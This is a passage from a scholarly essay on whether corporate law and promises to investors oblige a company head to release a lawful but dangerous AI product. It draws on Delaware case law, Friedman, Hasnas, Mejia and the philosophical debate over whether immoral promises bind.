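The American Law Institute's *Principles of Corporate Governance* (1994) allows more room for conscience than the Delaware cases do. Section 2.01 makes increasing corporate profit and shareholder gain the objective of a business corporation, with three qualifications that apply even if profit suffers. The corporation must obey the law to the same extent as a natural person. It may take into account ethical considerations that people reasonably regard as appropriate to the responsible conduct of business. It may also devote a reasonable amount of money to public welfare and charity.

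The qualification about ethics covers the company head fairly well. She acts within the *Principles* if she refuses to release a product because it would put the public in grave danger, even if she expects the refusal to cost the shareholders money. But the qualification uses the word "may", so a director who goes ahead with a lawful release does not breach this section either.

The institute is now replacing the *Principles* with a *Restatement of the Law, Corporate Governance*, and in 2022 its members approved a new statement of the corporation's objective, which varies by state. In states that follow the ordinary judge-made rule, the objective is to enhance the economic value of the corporation, within the law, for the benefit of its shareholders. In doing so, the corporation may consider its employees, suppliers and customers, its effects on the community and the environment, and ethical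 considerations related to responsible business. In states whose statutes let directors consider other groups, the corporation may also act for the benefit of those groups.

The new wording may give ethics less room in states of the first kind. The 1994 text allowed a corporation to give up profit for ethical reasons. The new text lists ethical considerations among the things a corporation may consider while it enhances its value, and only charitable spending is clearly still allowed "whether or not" it adds value. One could reply that considering something means letting it change the decision. Either way, judges may find the institute's texts persuasive but do not have to follow them.

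Laster observed that corporate officers, including chief executives, are agents as well as fiduciaries, so they have a duty of obedience that directors lack and may have to carry out a board decision they would not have made themselves. Under section 8.09 of the *Restatement of Agency (Third)*, which he cited, an agent must comply with her principal's lawful instructions but has no duty to obey an instruction to commit a crime or a tort. This is the modern counterpart of the Roman rule about shameful commissions, though the Roman jurists asked whether an act was shameful rather than whether it was unlawful.

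The older *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) came closer to the Roman rule. Section 385 required an agent to obey "reasonable directions", and under its commentary, reasonableness depended partly on business and professional ethics. Under the 2006 version, a company head has a weaker defence for refusing the board's instruction to release a dangerous but legal product. Like any agent, she can resign at any time, though she may have to pay damages if that breaches her contract.

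### Benefit corporations

Shareholders who want their directors to care about outsiders can use the company's charter, the document that creates it, rather than wait for judges. Laster explained that founders can write other aims into the charter, for example by limiting the company's purpose to businesses that do not gain at the expense of the economy as a whole. Acts outside such a purpose can be void.

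State legislatures have also created corporate forms that give directors broader duties. Maryland passed the first benefit corporation statute in 2010, and Delaware followed in 2013 with the public benefit corporation, which several AI companies have adopted. The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. In an ordinary corporation, the public's interests count only as a means to shareholder value. In a public benefit corporation they count for their own sake, so a director who refuses a lawful profit to protect the public is doing part of her job.

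The statute gives the public very little power. Directors owe no duty to people just because the company's conduct affects them, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing. A court will also accept any informed and disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The directors are freer to refuse a dangerous product than those of an ordinary corporation, but a board that favours profit is unlikely to lose a lawsuit over it.

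### Lawful, profitable and dangerous at once

The Delaware judges' division of labour works if legislators forbid dangerous conduct before companies engage in it. Leo Strine, who decided the Massey case, argued in 2012 that people should expect for-profit corporations to seek profit by every legal means, and should press for strong regulation instead of acting surprised. By 2021 he was less confident, writing in an article Laster quotes that economic elites use corporate power to make the political process less effective at protecting others. New technology is also a problem, because legislators can hardly forbid a danger that only the company's engineers have noticed.

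Directors' concern for the company gives other people some protection. In the Massey case, Strine doubted that Blankenship had knowingly risked destroying the Upper Big Branch mine, even if he cared little about the miners, because he hoped to profit from the mine. But that concern extends only as far as the value of the asset. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they paid for their shares.

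Suppose the AI company is worth $50 billion. If it releases its new system, there is a 90% chance that the company will be worth $100 billion and a 10% chance of a disaster that does $2 trillion of damage and makes the shares worthless. On average, the release would leave shareholders with $90 billion, which is $40 billion more than if the company held back. It would also impose an average loss of nearly $200 billion on everyone else, because the company's assets could pay for only a small fraction of the damage. A board that knew all this could still correctly conclude that the release maximizes the company's value.

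If no law forbids the release, the standard of conduct in an ordinary Delaware corporation seems to favour it. This is the closest these authorities come to a duty to endanger the public, and the duty is weak. No judge in these cases held a director liable for giving up lawful profit to protect outsiders from injury. If the company head's board refused, it would only have to say that a 10% chance of ruin was too high for a company built to last, and a court would be very unlikely to look further.

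Being candid would be riskier for her. If she said that the release was best for the shareholders but that she was refusing it purely for the sake of strangers, an investor could cite the Disney decision, which treats acting for a purpose other than the company's best interests as an example of bad faith. She could cite the *Principles* in reply, but a Delaware judge might not accept them. The law therefore gives directors who want to protect the public a motive to describe their decision as a business judgment, even if it is not one.

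### What directors believe the law demands

Directors who misunderstand the law might do harm that no court would ever have required of them. Two experiments bear on this.

The first concerned Panalba, an antibiotic sold by the American drug company Upjohn. In 1969 Upjohn resisted the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to take the drug off the market. J. Scott Armstrong turned the episode into a role-playing exercise, reported in *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977). Small groups playing the company's board learned that the drug was causing an estimated 14 to 22 deaths a year and that equally effective drugs without this danger were available. They then chose among options ranging from recalling the drug at once to continuing to sell it while using legal and political means to prevent a ban.

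None of the 57 boards in the basic version withdrew the drug, and 79% chose to fight the ban. When Armstrong asked people outside the exercise to judge the same decision, 97% called it irresponsible. In another version, he told the boards to represent everyone with an interest in the company and gave them estimates of what each option would cost each group. Fewer than a quarter then chose to fight the ban.

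Many of the participants were management students, and no real patients depended on them. They may also have been acting as they thought a hard-headed board would, but this objection is weaker than it looks, since real directors also act on ideas of what a board is for. Armstrong's colleagues ran the exercise in several countries, so the basic result did not depend on a single group of participants. In experiments published in 1991, Arthur Brief, Janet Dukerich and Lucinda Doran used the same case and found that people tended to follow the known views of the person they answered to.

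In *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility* (2007), Jacob Rose gave 34 directors of Fortune 200 companies hypothetical decisions in which the company could increase its profits by cutting down a mature forest or by releasing a dangerous toxin that no regulation covered. Thirty-one were willing to go ahead. Rose reported that the directors saw the ethical problem but believed corporate law required them to choose the legal option that did most for shareholder value. He concluded that more ethics teaching would have little effect on them.

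Only thirty-four directors took part, and their answers could not harm anyone. It is also hard to tell whether their view of the law caused their decisions or merely excused them, because a director who wants the profit has a reason to say that she had no choice. If they did believe that the law left them no room to refuse, they were partly right, since judges such as Laster do describe a duty to maximize long-term value, and the toxin was legal. But the business judgment rule would have protected a refusal that they honestly thought good for the company, and the *Principles* allowed for refusals on ethical grounds.

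## Stockholder theories and the promise to investors since 1970

Company law imposes duties on directors whether or not they have promised anything. Moral defences of the stockholder theory, the view that managers should run a company for its shareholders within certain limits, often start instead from an agreement in which investors hand over their money on terms that managers accept. If the company head's duty comes from such an agreement, it matters whether she made it and whether it could cover a product that endangers the public.

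### Other people's money

The economist Milton Friedman wrote the theory's best-known defence, *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970), for the *New York Times Magazine*. He described executives as employees of the people who own the business. In his view, they should run it as the owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible. He criticised executives who hold down a price to help fight inflation, spend more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interests require, or hire the long-term unemployed instead of better qualified people. He thought such executives spend other people's money on a social purpose, in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and deciding how to use the proceeds, although nobody elected them. Executives remain free to give away their own money, or to leave a job for reasons of conscience, because they then act for themselves.

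Friedman wrote about agents and contracts, not promises. The philosopher John Hasnas made the agreement explicit in *The Social Responsibility of Corporations and How to Make It Work* (1994), where he pointed out that stockholders advance their money on the condition that managers use it as the stockholders wish. Managers who accept the money and then pursue social goals that the stockholders have not authorised spend other people's money without their consent. The argument the two men share can be set out in five steps.

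1. Investors give managers money on the condition that it serves the investors' ends.
2. The managers accept the money on that condition.
3. In an ordinary company, the investors' end is the highest return on their money.
4. Someone who obtains money by agreeing to a condition must keep to it, unless the people who gave the money release her.
5. Therefore managers must seek the highest return, and they wrong the investors if they sacrifice it to some other purpose without their consent.

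Hasnas defended the fourth step in *The Normative Theories of Business Ethics* (1998). He argued that someone who breaks an agreement that induced another person to deal with him uses that person merely as a means to his own ends, and so violates Immanuel Kant's principle of respect for persons.

The third step is an assumption about what investors want, and both men allowed exceptions to it. Friedman noted that people may set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, and its manager then owes them those services rather than a profit. Hasnas thought managers must follow whatever purposes the investors have indicated, even if that reduces profit. So the theory is mainly about keeping an agreement, and profit matters only because most investors want it.

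The conclusion also covers a company head who keeps a product off the market, which forgoes profit without spending the investors' money. Friedman treated the two alike, since he counted holding down a price as spending shareholders' money. Von Kriegstein (2015), in *Shareholder Primacy and Deontology*, objects that shareholders own a company in a much weaker sense than people own their cars. They cannot take its assets for their own use, for example, and their ownership does not make the company's largest possible profit theirs. If he is right, a manager who forgoes a profit wrongs the shareholders only if she agreed to pursue it, so the argument depends entirely on the agreement.

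### Three limits on the duty

Friedman stated the limits of the duty in two ways. Early in the essay he wrote that executives must keep to society's basic rules, both those in law and those "embodied in ethical custom". At the end he quoted a sentence from his book *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) saying that business must stay within the rules of the game, which means, in the wording Elrick and Thies reproduce, "open and free competition without deception or fraud".

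These statements give different results for a lawful but dangerous product. Exposing strangers to grave danger for money violates ethical custom, so under the first statement the promise to investors never covered it. The second rules out cheating and restricting competition, so a company that breaks no law and is honest about the danger would seem to satisfy it.

Hasnas preferred the second, because he thought the first reduced the theory to the trivial advice that one should pursue profit ethically. He also dropped the requirement of free competition, because people no longer regard it as unethical to lobby the government for favours, and companies often need to do so in self-defence. On his version, managers must obey the law as it stands and deal honestly, and society must impose any further restrictions through legislation. Hasnas called this an "ethical division of labor". He accepted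 that managers' ethical obligations would change whenever the law did.

This division of labour has the same weakness as the Delaware judges' version, since legislators cannot forbid a danger they have not heard of. The wider limit may be too trivial to tell managers much, but that does not make it false. An investor who accepts that managers should pursue profit ethically cannot complain when they do.

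Friedman's wider limit is vague, however. He listed extra spending to reduce pollution among the things executives should not do on their own initiative, so he cannot have thought that ethical custom forbids all lawful pollution. But he did not say how bad pollution must be before ethical custom forbids it. Custom might allow smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing but forbid poison in their drinking water.

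Easterbrook and Fischel drew the limit more narrowly than either of them. They claimed that managers should break economic regulations when doing so is profitable in an article about takeovers, *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (1982). They argued there that a company's managers should not use antitrust law to fight off a bid that would benefit shareholders. Managers, they wrote, "are not free to pursue their own conceptions of the public interest" at investors' expense. On this view, a manager who obeys a regulation at a loss is pursuing her own idea of the public good.

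The journalist Russell Mokhiber made the claim notorious in *Rotten to the Core*, written after the collapse of Enron, where he presented it as the creed of the corporate world. But Easterbrook and Fischel exclude laws against violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves, much as Grotius did when he described what nobody can promise. Under their theory, a manager could exceed a production quota and pay the fine, but the theory does not support having a rival beaten up. A product that puts many lives at risk is hard to place between these two examples, especially if no law covers it.

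### Whether anybody made the promise

Von Kriegstein looked for the agreement that the argument requires and reports, relying on the law professor Lynn Stout, that executives' employment contracts and corporate charters typically don't mention maximizing profit. If managers have promised to do so, the promise must be implicit. One sign of such a promise would be courts reading it into these documents, which they almost never do, despite the fame of *Dodge v. Ford*. Under the business judgment rule, directors must serve the corporation, and he thinks judges have wisely left open whether the corporation's interests are the same as the shareholders'.

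Stout's *The Dumbest Business Idea Ever. The Myth of Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2013) attacked the whole doctrine, including the belief that shareholders own the corporation. Cooley's *Are Shareholders Hurting Companies?*, a law firm's summary of similar arguments, adds that directors may use profits to pay employees more or invest in research. On this view, the law gives shareholders special consideration only during takeovers and in bankruptcy, where they receive what remains after the company pays everyone else.

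Lawyers still dispute this reading of the law. Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, supports part of it, arguing that managers have considerable discretion to give up profit for the public good. He thinks they would have it even if the law aimed only at maximum profit, because courts that left them no discretion would do more harm than good. Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, finds it shocking that eminent professors deny a duty to shareholders. In his view the Delaware Supreme Court settled the matter long ago, and he cites its Unocal decision (1985) on a company's defences against a takeover. Laster's opinion in the Meta case, which von Kriegstein could not have known, also supports Miller's view. An investor in a Delaware company can now reasonably expect its directors to aim at long-term value for shareholders.

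But a duty that judges impose is not a promise. The best way to find a general promise to investors is probably to say that a director agrees to the duties of the post when she takes it. She would then have agreed to those duties as the law defines them. They do not include breaking the law, and they leave decisions about risk almost entirely to her honest judgment.

Easterbrook and Fischel argued in later work that the promise comes from what investors expect. People who buy shares in an ordinary company expect managers to put investors' return first, and that expectation helps persuade them to invest. Managers who pursue something else therefore break a promise that helped raise the money.

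Von Kriegstein replies that this begs the question. People often expect things that nobody has promised them, so an expectation matters only if it is reasonable. Since companies rarely promise maximum profit and courts rarely enforce it, he sees no reason why shareholders should expect their interests to prevail over everyone else's. That expectation would be reasonable if managers already had a duty to put shareholders first, but the argument was supposed to establish that duty. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Shareholders vs. Stakeholders Debate* adds that investors have not always expected managers to pursue profit as they do today, and that Friedman's own arguments helped change their expectations.

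His objection is good, although the expectation need not be circular. Managers often own shares, and a low share price makes a takeover more likely, so investors can predict that managers will seek profit without assuming that they must. But even a reliable prediction is not a promise. Investors' expectations also have limits. Someone who buys shares in a drug company expects it to try hard to make money, but she would be surprised to learn that her shares gave her a right to have it sell a drug its managers knew was lethal.

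It is also unclear who made the promise, and to whom. Most shareholders in a large company bought their shares from other shareholders and gave the company nothing, so the first step of the argument is not true of them. The managers may have joined long after the company raised its capital. Perhaps the company made the promise, and the right to performance passes to each new owner with the shares. That is reasonable, but the manager would then be acting for the company that promised, and her own duty would come from her agreement with it.

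None of this applies to a founder who tells particular investors that she will seek the highest return and then takes their money. Von Kriegstein accepts that such promises exist and objects only to basing a general theory on them. He also thinks the contractual argument could strengthen an independent case for putting shareholders first. The case he considers most promising is that everybody, including workers and customers, does better when managers answer to shareholders. Because that case depends on everybody benefiting, it would be a poor reason for exposing everybody to a disaster.

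### Loyalty without a promise

In 2003 the philosopher Alexei Marcoux proposed a defence of the stockholder theory that does not need a promise. He compared shareholders with patients, clients and wards. A client gives her lawyer control of her case, so the lawyer can do damage that is hard to undo, which Marcoux called control vulnerability. The lawyer also soon knows more about the case than she does, which he called information vulnerability. Even the best lawyer in the world becomes vulnerable in both ways when she hires another to represent her, so neither depends on ignorance. Shareholders likewise hand over control to managers, who know far more about the business than they do. Marcoux concluded that morality requires managers to be the shareholders' fiduciaries, whatever their contracts say, and that managers cannot be anyone else's fiduciaries because nobody can put more than one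 group first.

Marcoux thought other groups did not need this protection because their contracts are nearly complete. An employee who does not receive her pay can see that something is wrong and sue. The economist David Friedman, Milton Friedman's son, makes a similar comparison in *Stockholders vs Stakeholders*. A customer who decides against a $40,000 Ford leaves the company with an unsold car instead of $40,000. A shareholder who sells $40,000 of Ford stock takes nothing from Ford, because the money comes from whoever buys the shares.

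Von Kriegstein answers that employees' contracts are far from complete. Companies hire employees instead of buying each piece of work from a contractor largely because nobody can write down in advance everything a job will involve. If incomplete contracts create fiduciary duties, and managers can owe such duties to only one group, a company with shareholders would act immorally by hiring anybody. He thinks the comparison between investors and patients fails because a patient can change doctors but cannot do without one, whereas an investor who dislikes being vulnerable can lend the company money or buy its bonds. He suggests that vulnerability creates a moral claim to a fiduciary's loyalty only when people cannot avoid it.

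If that is right, outsiders often have a stronger complaint than shareholders. People who live near a dangerous factory cannot sell their exposure to it, and may not know about it. Their vulnerability does not make the factory's managers their fiduciaries, but it does mean that shareholders' vulnerability is a poor reason for ranking returns above the neighbours' safety. Loyalty has limits even in Marcoux's own examples, since a doctor may not take a kidney from an unwilling stranger to save her patient.

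### What the promise can cover

Suppose, then, that the company head did make the promise. Dennis Quinn and Thomas Jones argued in *An Agent Morality View of Business Policy* (1995) that a manager has a moral reason to keep such an agreement only if she accepts that people should honour their agreements and not lie. They argued that she cannot then consistently reject two equally basic principles, that people should avoid harming others and should respect their autonomy. The duty to increase shareholders' wealth derives from ordinary morality and so cannot set the rest of it aside. Managers must first avoid harming others, and may then seek profit for shareholders.

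The argument works well against Hasnas because he used the principle of respect for persons himself. He used it to criticise the stakeholder theory, which holds that managers should balance the interests of everyone with a stake in the company, such as employees, customers, suppliers and the local community. He argued that respect for these people means that nobody may force them to deal with the company without their consent, and that the company must honour its contracts with them. It does not give them a say in running the company. But people who face a grave danger from a product they never bought have not consented to anything. If breaking an agreement with investors is wrong because it disregards their consent, exposing strangers to that danger seems wrong for the same reason.

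A defender of the stockholder theory could avoid this objection by denying that the four principles must be accepted or rejected together. Hobbes, at least as Owens reads him, would have denied it, because he traced every obligation to a covenant. Few people who believe that managers have a duty to investors would agree with him.

Hughes (2019), in *Exploitation, Deontological Constraints, and Shareholder Theory*, explains why a stockholder theorist needs deontological constraints, which limit how people may pursue even a good end. Someone who accepts such a constraint against lying, for example, should not lie even to prevent five other lies. Hughes argues that the claim that managers do the most good overall by serving shareholders cannot replace these constraints, using the philosopher Peter Unger's case of a wealth manager who could secretly embezzle money from a billionaire and give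 it to a charity that would save lives. If only the total good mattered, the manager should take the money.

Hughes's other example is a real one, Merck's development of the drug ivermectin against river blindness. The patients could not have paid even $1 a pill, and Merck later gave the drug away. Ivermectin stood to save hundreds of thousands of people from blindness, so a manager who cared only about total welfare would have had to develop it even at a small loss to Merck. A duty to put shareholders first therefore needs some other basis, such as respect for their property, their vulnerability or an implicit promise to them. Hughes argues that a theorist who relies on one such constraint on maximizing welfare must also consider which others there are.

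Hughes, writing about low wages and high drug prices, criticizes the "non-worseness principle", which holds that a deal cannot be morally worse than no deal if it benefits both sides, both consent to it and it harms nobody else. He argues that stockholder theorists have no good way to defend this principle. Even if he is wrong about wages, the principle would not justify a company in endangering the public, because it does not cover deals that harm outsiders.

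He also describes an implicit promise that a corporation might make to investors. When it sells shares, it may present itself as an enterprise that will put shareholders first "to the extent it is morally permissible to do so". It has then promised to generally maximise profit, but a manager who refuses a wrongful profit does not break that promise, much as Aquinas thought that a promise of obedience does not include wrongful commands. This reading is sensible even if the company never states the qualification, since few investors would ask to be put first even when doing so is wrong.

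Replying to Hasnas in 1999, Daniel Palmer said he thought overall welfare clearly favours the stakeholder theory. He agreed with Hasnas that managers are under a constraint not to break faith with stockholders, but denied that this counts against the stakeholder theory. Using Ross's idea of prima facie duties, he treated the obligation to stockholders as one among several, which managers must weigh against what they owe to others.

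Quinn and Jones put the duty not to harm before the promise to investors, while Palmer weighs the promise against other duties. For Palmer, the promise exists even when it requires something wrong, but stronger duties override it. This is a plausible account of small conflicts, such as whether to close a shop that loses a little money but employs half a village. In serious conflicts, it leaves open how large an investment must be to justify some risk to other people, and Ross offered no scale for such comparisons.

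### Which duties a manager takes over

Shareholders could try to escape a duty by saying that they have left the business to a manager, and the manager could try to escape it by saying that she has promised to serve the shareholders. If both excuses worked, nobody would be responsible for what the company did. The philosopher Thomas Pogge objected to this as a kind of moral incoherence, and suggested that hiring an agent should not change anybody's moral obligations. Rodin (2005), in *The ownership model of business ethics*, thinks that both Pogge and Milton Friedman overlooked how responsibilities are spread among people in business. Rodin separates minimal obligations, which come from justice and people's rights, from more extensive ones.

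Mejia (2019), in *Weeding Out Flawed Versions of Shareholder Primacy*, develops a similar idea in more detail. Some obligations leave no latitude and require compliance every time, such as the obligation not to murder. He calls these nonelective. Discretionary obligations, such as the obligation to help people in need, bind everyone but leave room to decide when and how to fulfil them. An obligation passes from shareholders to their manager if it meets two conditions:

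1. It would bind the shareholders if they ran the business themselves.
2. Shareholders who lived up to what morality requires would want their manager to fulfil it for them.

Charity usually fails the second condition. Some shareholders are rich and others are struggling, they care about different causes, and people express who they are by choosing whom to help. A manager should therefore normally pay the money out to shareholders and let them give it away. Shareholders can agree otherwise, as at Target, an American retailer that gives 5% of its profits to charity.

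Nonelective obligations pass to the manager because they bind every shareholder in the same way, so there are no personal differences for her to respect. Shareholders also appoint managers to avoid having to run the business themselves, so it would make little sense for them to keep, for example, the job of paying each employee's wages.

Mejia takes his main example from the philosopher Denis Arnold's account of Texaco's oil extraction in Ecuador. Villagers reported cattle with their stomachs rotted out, ruined crops and fish vanishing from the rivers, and many communities had to drink and bathe in water with high levels of carcinogens. According to Arnold, Texaco complied with the law, honoured its contracts and did not deceive, steal from or coerce anyone. It therefore met Hasnas's requirements. Yet no morally decent shareholder running the company himself would have felt entitled to a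 profit made this way, so Texaco's managers were not entitled to pursue it for him.

Mejia's theory explains what is right in Friedman's essay. An executive who uses company money to fight inflation or poverty is carrying out the shareholders' discretionary obligation, and they can reasonably object. They cannot object in this way if she refuses to poison a river, because they were not free to poison it themselves. Like Locke on political power, Mejia argues that a principal cannot give an agent more authority than the principal has.

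Mejia's account is less helpful about risk. He rejects a general duty not to harm as the basis of a manager's obligations, partly because a company may properly ruin a competitor with a better product or close a factory. Because only some harms are permissible, he needs a way to tell which obligations leave no latitude. His test is what decent shareholders would do if they had the manager's information. They would still sell cars and medicines, though these kill some people. The test gives a clear answer when the danger is grave and the shareholders know they could never pay for the damage, but not when the manager and her engineers disagree about how likely the danger is.

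Mejia also defines the duty by what moral shareholders would want rather than what actual shareholders want. He does this so that unscrupulous shareholders cannot oblige a manager to act unfairly. But the promise argument concerned actual people and the conditions they set when they handed over their money. Hasnas, who thinks business ethics must rest on individual consent, could object that nobody agreed to serve an imaginary shareholder.

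Hughes's reading avoids the difficulty as long as the terms leave moral limits unspoken. But suppose an investor asks the company head to pursue the highest return whatever the danger to other people, and she agrees and takes his money. She cannot then say that the promise silently excluded the danger, just as the keeper of the sword could not claim an unspoken exception for madness when the owner had foreseen it. Quinn, Jones and Mejia would all say that she must not keep such a promise, but that does not settle whether it bound her at all, or whether she wrongs the investor by breaking it.

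## Whether immoral promises bind: the dispute since 2006

Since 2006 philosophers have argued more directly about whether a promise binds when it openly requires a wrong, as the company head's would have if she had agreed to ignore any danger to other people. Seana Shiffrin and Gary Watson hold that people cannot give themselves a duty to do what is inherently wrong, so the promise is void. Margaret Gilbert and David Owens think an immoral promise can bind even though one ought to break it. Stefan Riedener and Philipp Schwind think such a promise creates no duty to do the wrong but may create a duty to do something else.

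### Why the promise might be void

How far the power to promise extends may depend on its purpose. In *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, Shiffrin (2007) starts from the part promises play in people's closest relationships, rather than from the old puzzle of how anyone can create a duty just by declaring it, which she writes has never gripped her. For example, someone who gives up a job to move to her partner's city should not have to depend on his continuing to want her there.

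A power that exists for this purpose might have limits, since friends can be close and treat each other as equals without being able to bind themselves to rob a bank for each other. In a 2011 paper Shiffrin argued that a promisor cannot create a duty to do something immoral by promising to do it. Liberto (2015), in *Promising Sex*, says that such a promise "misfires", as does a promise about the past. A student who falsely says "I promise I have finished my homework" has lied, but she has not broken a promise, because a promise has to concern the future.

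Shiffrin thinks that Sam's own wrong was to present his promise to the robbers as binding, and that this would still be wrong even if he misled no one because his friends knew that nobody can bind himself to rob a bank. Owens asks what sort of wrong this is and whom it wrongs. It cannot be quite the same as the student's wrong, since Sam may have sincerely meant his promise.

In 2009, Watson treated promising as one of many ways people change what they owe each other by saying so. Others include giving orders, making gifts and accepting invitations. On this view, promising is not unusual in having limits. An officer cannot order a soldier to marry someone, and nobody can give away her neighbour's car. Watson also agreed with Thomson that a promise fails when the promisee was at fault in accepting it.

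The main attraction of the view is that a void promise has no weight, no matter how many people it is made to. Smith's arithmetic left it possible that Sam could make robbing the bank right by promising enough people that he would do it.

Shiffrin and Watson allow that two conflicting promises can sometimes both bind, even though keeping either one means letting someone down. They therefore have to explain how a double booking differs from a promise to rob a bank.

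### Gilbert on joint commitment

Gilbert starts from the thought that anyone who makes a promise is obligated to keep it, whatever he promised. She explains this by what she calls joint commitment, in which two or more people commit to do something as a body and each then owes it to the others to do his part. If two people set out on a walk together and one turns back without a word, the other can object, though nothing of moral importance depended on the walk. Gilbert (2015) argues in *Joint Commitment* that this idea informs much of human behaviour, including agreements, and that a particular kind of right comes with it.

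In a review of Gilbert's 2006 book *A Theory of Political Obligation*, Lefkowitz explains that Gilbert uses the same idea to argue that members of a political society are obligated to uphold its institutions. These obligations come from the structure of the commitment, not the merits of its aim, so they hold even when the shared aim is immoral. Sam's friends therefore have standing to demand that he drive. But in Gilbert's view such an obligation is not a moral requirement, and morality requires Sam to break his promise.

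This account describes criminals rather well. Robbers who would never claim that robbery is right still reproach a man who lets the gang down, and the reproach makes some sense. But we learn little about what Sam morally owes his friends from being told that he has a non-moral obligation.

*The Bounds of Morality* (2018), a reply to Gilbert, argues that moral requirements alone can sometimes both hold regardless of their content and give one particular person the standing to demand performance. A related part of Gilbert's argument implies that they never can. If they can, we could explain the promisee's standing in moral terms, and the immorality of what he asked for might count against that standing.

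### Owens and the driver who stays home

Owens used to hold something like Grotius's view, that we cannot promise to do what is wrong in itself but can make conflicting promises. He had changed his mind by 2012. In his 2016 paper he is inclined to think that people's existing duties do not, as such, limit what they can bind themselves to do.

Owens looks for the three marks of obligation in Sam's case. Suppose first that Sam drives the car because he gave his word, though he doesn't need the money. Owens thinks this would be wrong but intelligible. Because he promised, it would also make sense for Sam to ignore the risk to himself in deciding whether to turn up. So the promise gives the act a point and excludes some considerations from his deliberation, as ordinary promises do.

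Suppose instead that he stays home. Owens thinks it could be fitting for Sam to feel guilty about letting his friends down. Mixed feelings seem right here. A decent person would think mostly about the robbery he had avoided and be relieved, but we would not admire someone who did not care at all that he had given his word, or how his friends took it.

One could accept these descriptions and still deny that Sam had an obligation. A man who has forgotten that he already repaid a loan may pay it again. We can understand why he does it, and he properly ignores the other things he would like to do with the money, yet he owes nothing. Sam's driving might likewise make sense only because he wrongly thinks he has to do it.

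Owens replies that anyone who says this needs a theory to show that Sam is wrong. He examines the natural right theory, on which people can bind themselves only in matters they were free to decide, and theories that treat promising as a social practice. He thinks neither gives a clear reason to void all immoral promises, and that we should therefore take the marks at face value. His conclusion depends a good deal on his criticism of other theories, so a better theory could reopen the question.

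### Releasing Sam before the raid

Owens's most ingenious argument concerns his opponents' usual concession that Sam may behave badly by staying home, depending on his motive. They accept that Sam has nothing to feel guilty about if he stays home because of scruples, but that he does if he merely loses his nerve. Owens thinks that they cannot explain the second case without admitting that the promise bound Sam. The argument has five steps.

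1. Before the raid, Sam starts to lose his nerve, and his friends notice.
2. They decide that he isn't worth the trouble and release him from his promise.
3. This should be a relief to Sam, because he has now avoided doing something that would have deserved guilt.
4. What he has avoided is not the wrong of being a coward, since he has already shown himself to be one.
5. So he has avoided the wrong of breaking faith with his friends, and staying home could be that wrong only if the promise bound him.

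Shiffrin's point about misrepresentation does not explain why Sam seems to have less to answer for once his friends release him from his promise. If he did wrong by claiming to take on an impossible obligation, he did it when he promised, and his friends cannot undo that by releasing him.

The third step is the weak point. When Sam's friends release him, they also stop expecting him, and that alone would spare him from doing some wrongs. If he just failed to turn up, he might leave them outside the bank with the police on the way. Owens answers that breaking a promise can warrant guilt even when it has no bad consequences. When it does have bad consequences, he adds, the promisor blames himself for them largely because he promised. People feel much better about disappointing others if they never promised anything.

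That last observation is true, but Shiffrin could use it too. Sam deliberately led his friends to count on him, with words that people use to make binding promises. That makes him more responsible for their expectations than if they had arisen by accident, whether or not the words bound him. A case that could separate the two explanations is one where the friends have a second driver ready, so that Sam's absence would not disrupt their plans. If Sam should still be relieved when they release him, Owens is probably right. I doubt that many people have a firm opinion about this, and any remaining relief could come from avoiding an awkward conversation.

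Hart's view that a right justifies some use of force made the robbers' claim on Sam look alarming, but Liberto gives a more modest account of a promisee's right, partly drawn from Owens. If she promises her ruby ring to Meena and then keeps it, she wrongs Meena, but Meena may not take the ring. If she promises to stay for dinner and gets up to leave, Meena may not lock the door. Meena has gained the authority to decide whether Liberto wrongs her by breaking the promise. So one could hold that Sam wrongs the robbers by breaking his promise without thinking that they may force him to drive.

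### Finding the line

Because Shiffrin and Watson want to void Sam's promise without voiding every double booking, they have to say which acts are wrong in themselves. Owens doubts that they can. Security firms empty bank vaults under contract and surgeons rightly stick knives into people, so neither act is wrong in itself. Theft and assault may always be wrong, but Sam's friends did not ask him to help with theft as such. They would have been delighted if the money had turned out to be free for the taking. Theft as such would matter only to someone like an anarchist who wanted a robbery for political reasons.

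Another possibility is that a promise is void whenever somebody foresees that keeping it will wrong someone. If the promisor's foresight voided a promise, nobody could knowingly make two conflicting promises that both bind, and Owens thinks people can. The other option is that the promisee's foresight voids it, which is close to Thomson's test of whether the promisee was at fault. Owens offers two cases against this option.

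In the first, a man refuses to lend a book to Ada, who needs it badly, and then promises it to Bella, whom he finds more charming. Ada then persuades him to promise it to her. She knows that he can keep this promise only by breaking his word to Bella, but she may think that he should never have promised it to Bella and that it is up to him to resolve the conflict. His promise to Ada seems valid.

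In the second case, a friend who is spending the year in Australia insists on being your best man. You cannot see how he will manage it, given the cost and his duties to his work and family, but you accept. If he later tries to back out, he can't claim that you should have refused his offer and that he was therefore never bound.

Neither case is much like accepting an offer of murder. Thomson could say that a promisee's fault depends on how serious the wrong is and whether it is any of her business how the promisor avoids it. Ada may leave it to the owner to deal with Bella, but nobody may leave it to a would-be killer to avoid the killing. This answers both cases, but it leaves no sharp line between promisees who are at fault and those who are not.

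Some people who think that immoral promises are void accept that it is hard to say which promises are immoral. Guerra-Pujol (2016), in *Immoral Promises*, uses an example from the television series *Breaking Bad*, in which Walter White and his former student Jesse Pinkman agree to make and sell methamphetamine. He concludes that an inherently immoral promise cannot bind, and that we have to distinguish such promises from others. But he suspects that, without a universal moral code, we have no general way to say which promises are bad.

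Walter gets Jesse to agree to make the drug partly by threatening to report him to the police. Guerra-Pujol thinks the threat makes no difference, because Jesse would owe Walter nothing even if he had agreed freely. Someone who thinks immoral promises bind might have to say the threat matters, since it could be what cancels Jesse's obligation. It seems odd that Jesse should need that excuse, which favours Guerra-Pujol's view.

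Owens draws his own boundary using the example of military orders. An army could not work if an order lapsed whenever a soldier reasonably thought it required him to breach some other duty. A soldier told to commandeer a private car may set aside his doubts about whether he should, because he has his orders. But if his officer tells him to kill a large number of innocent civilians, he has to judge for himself.

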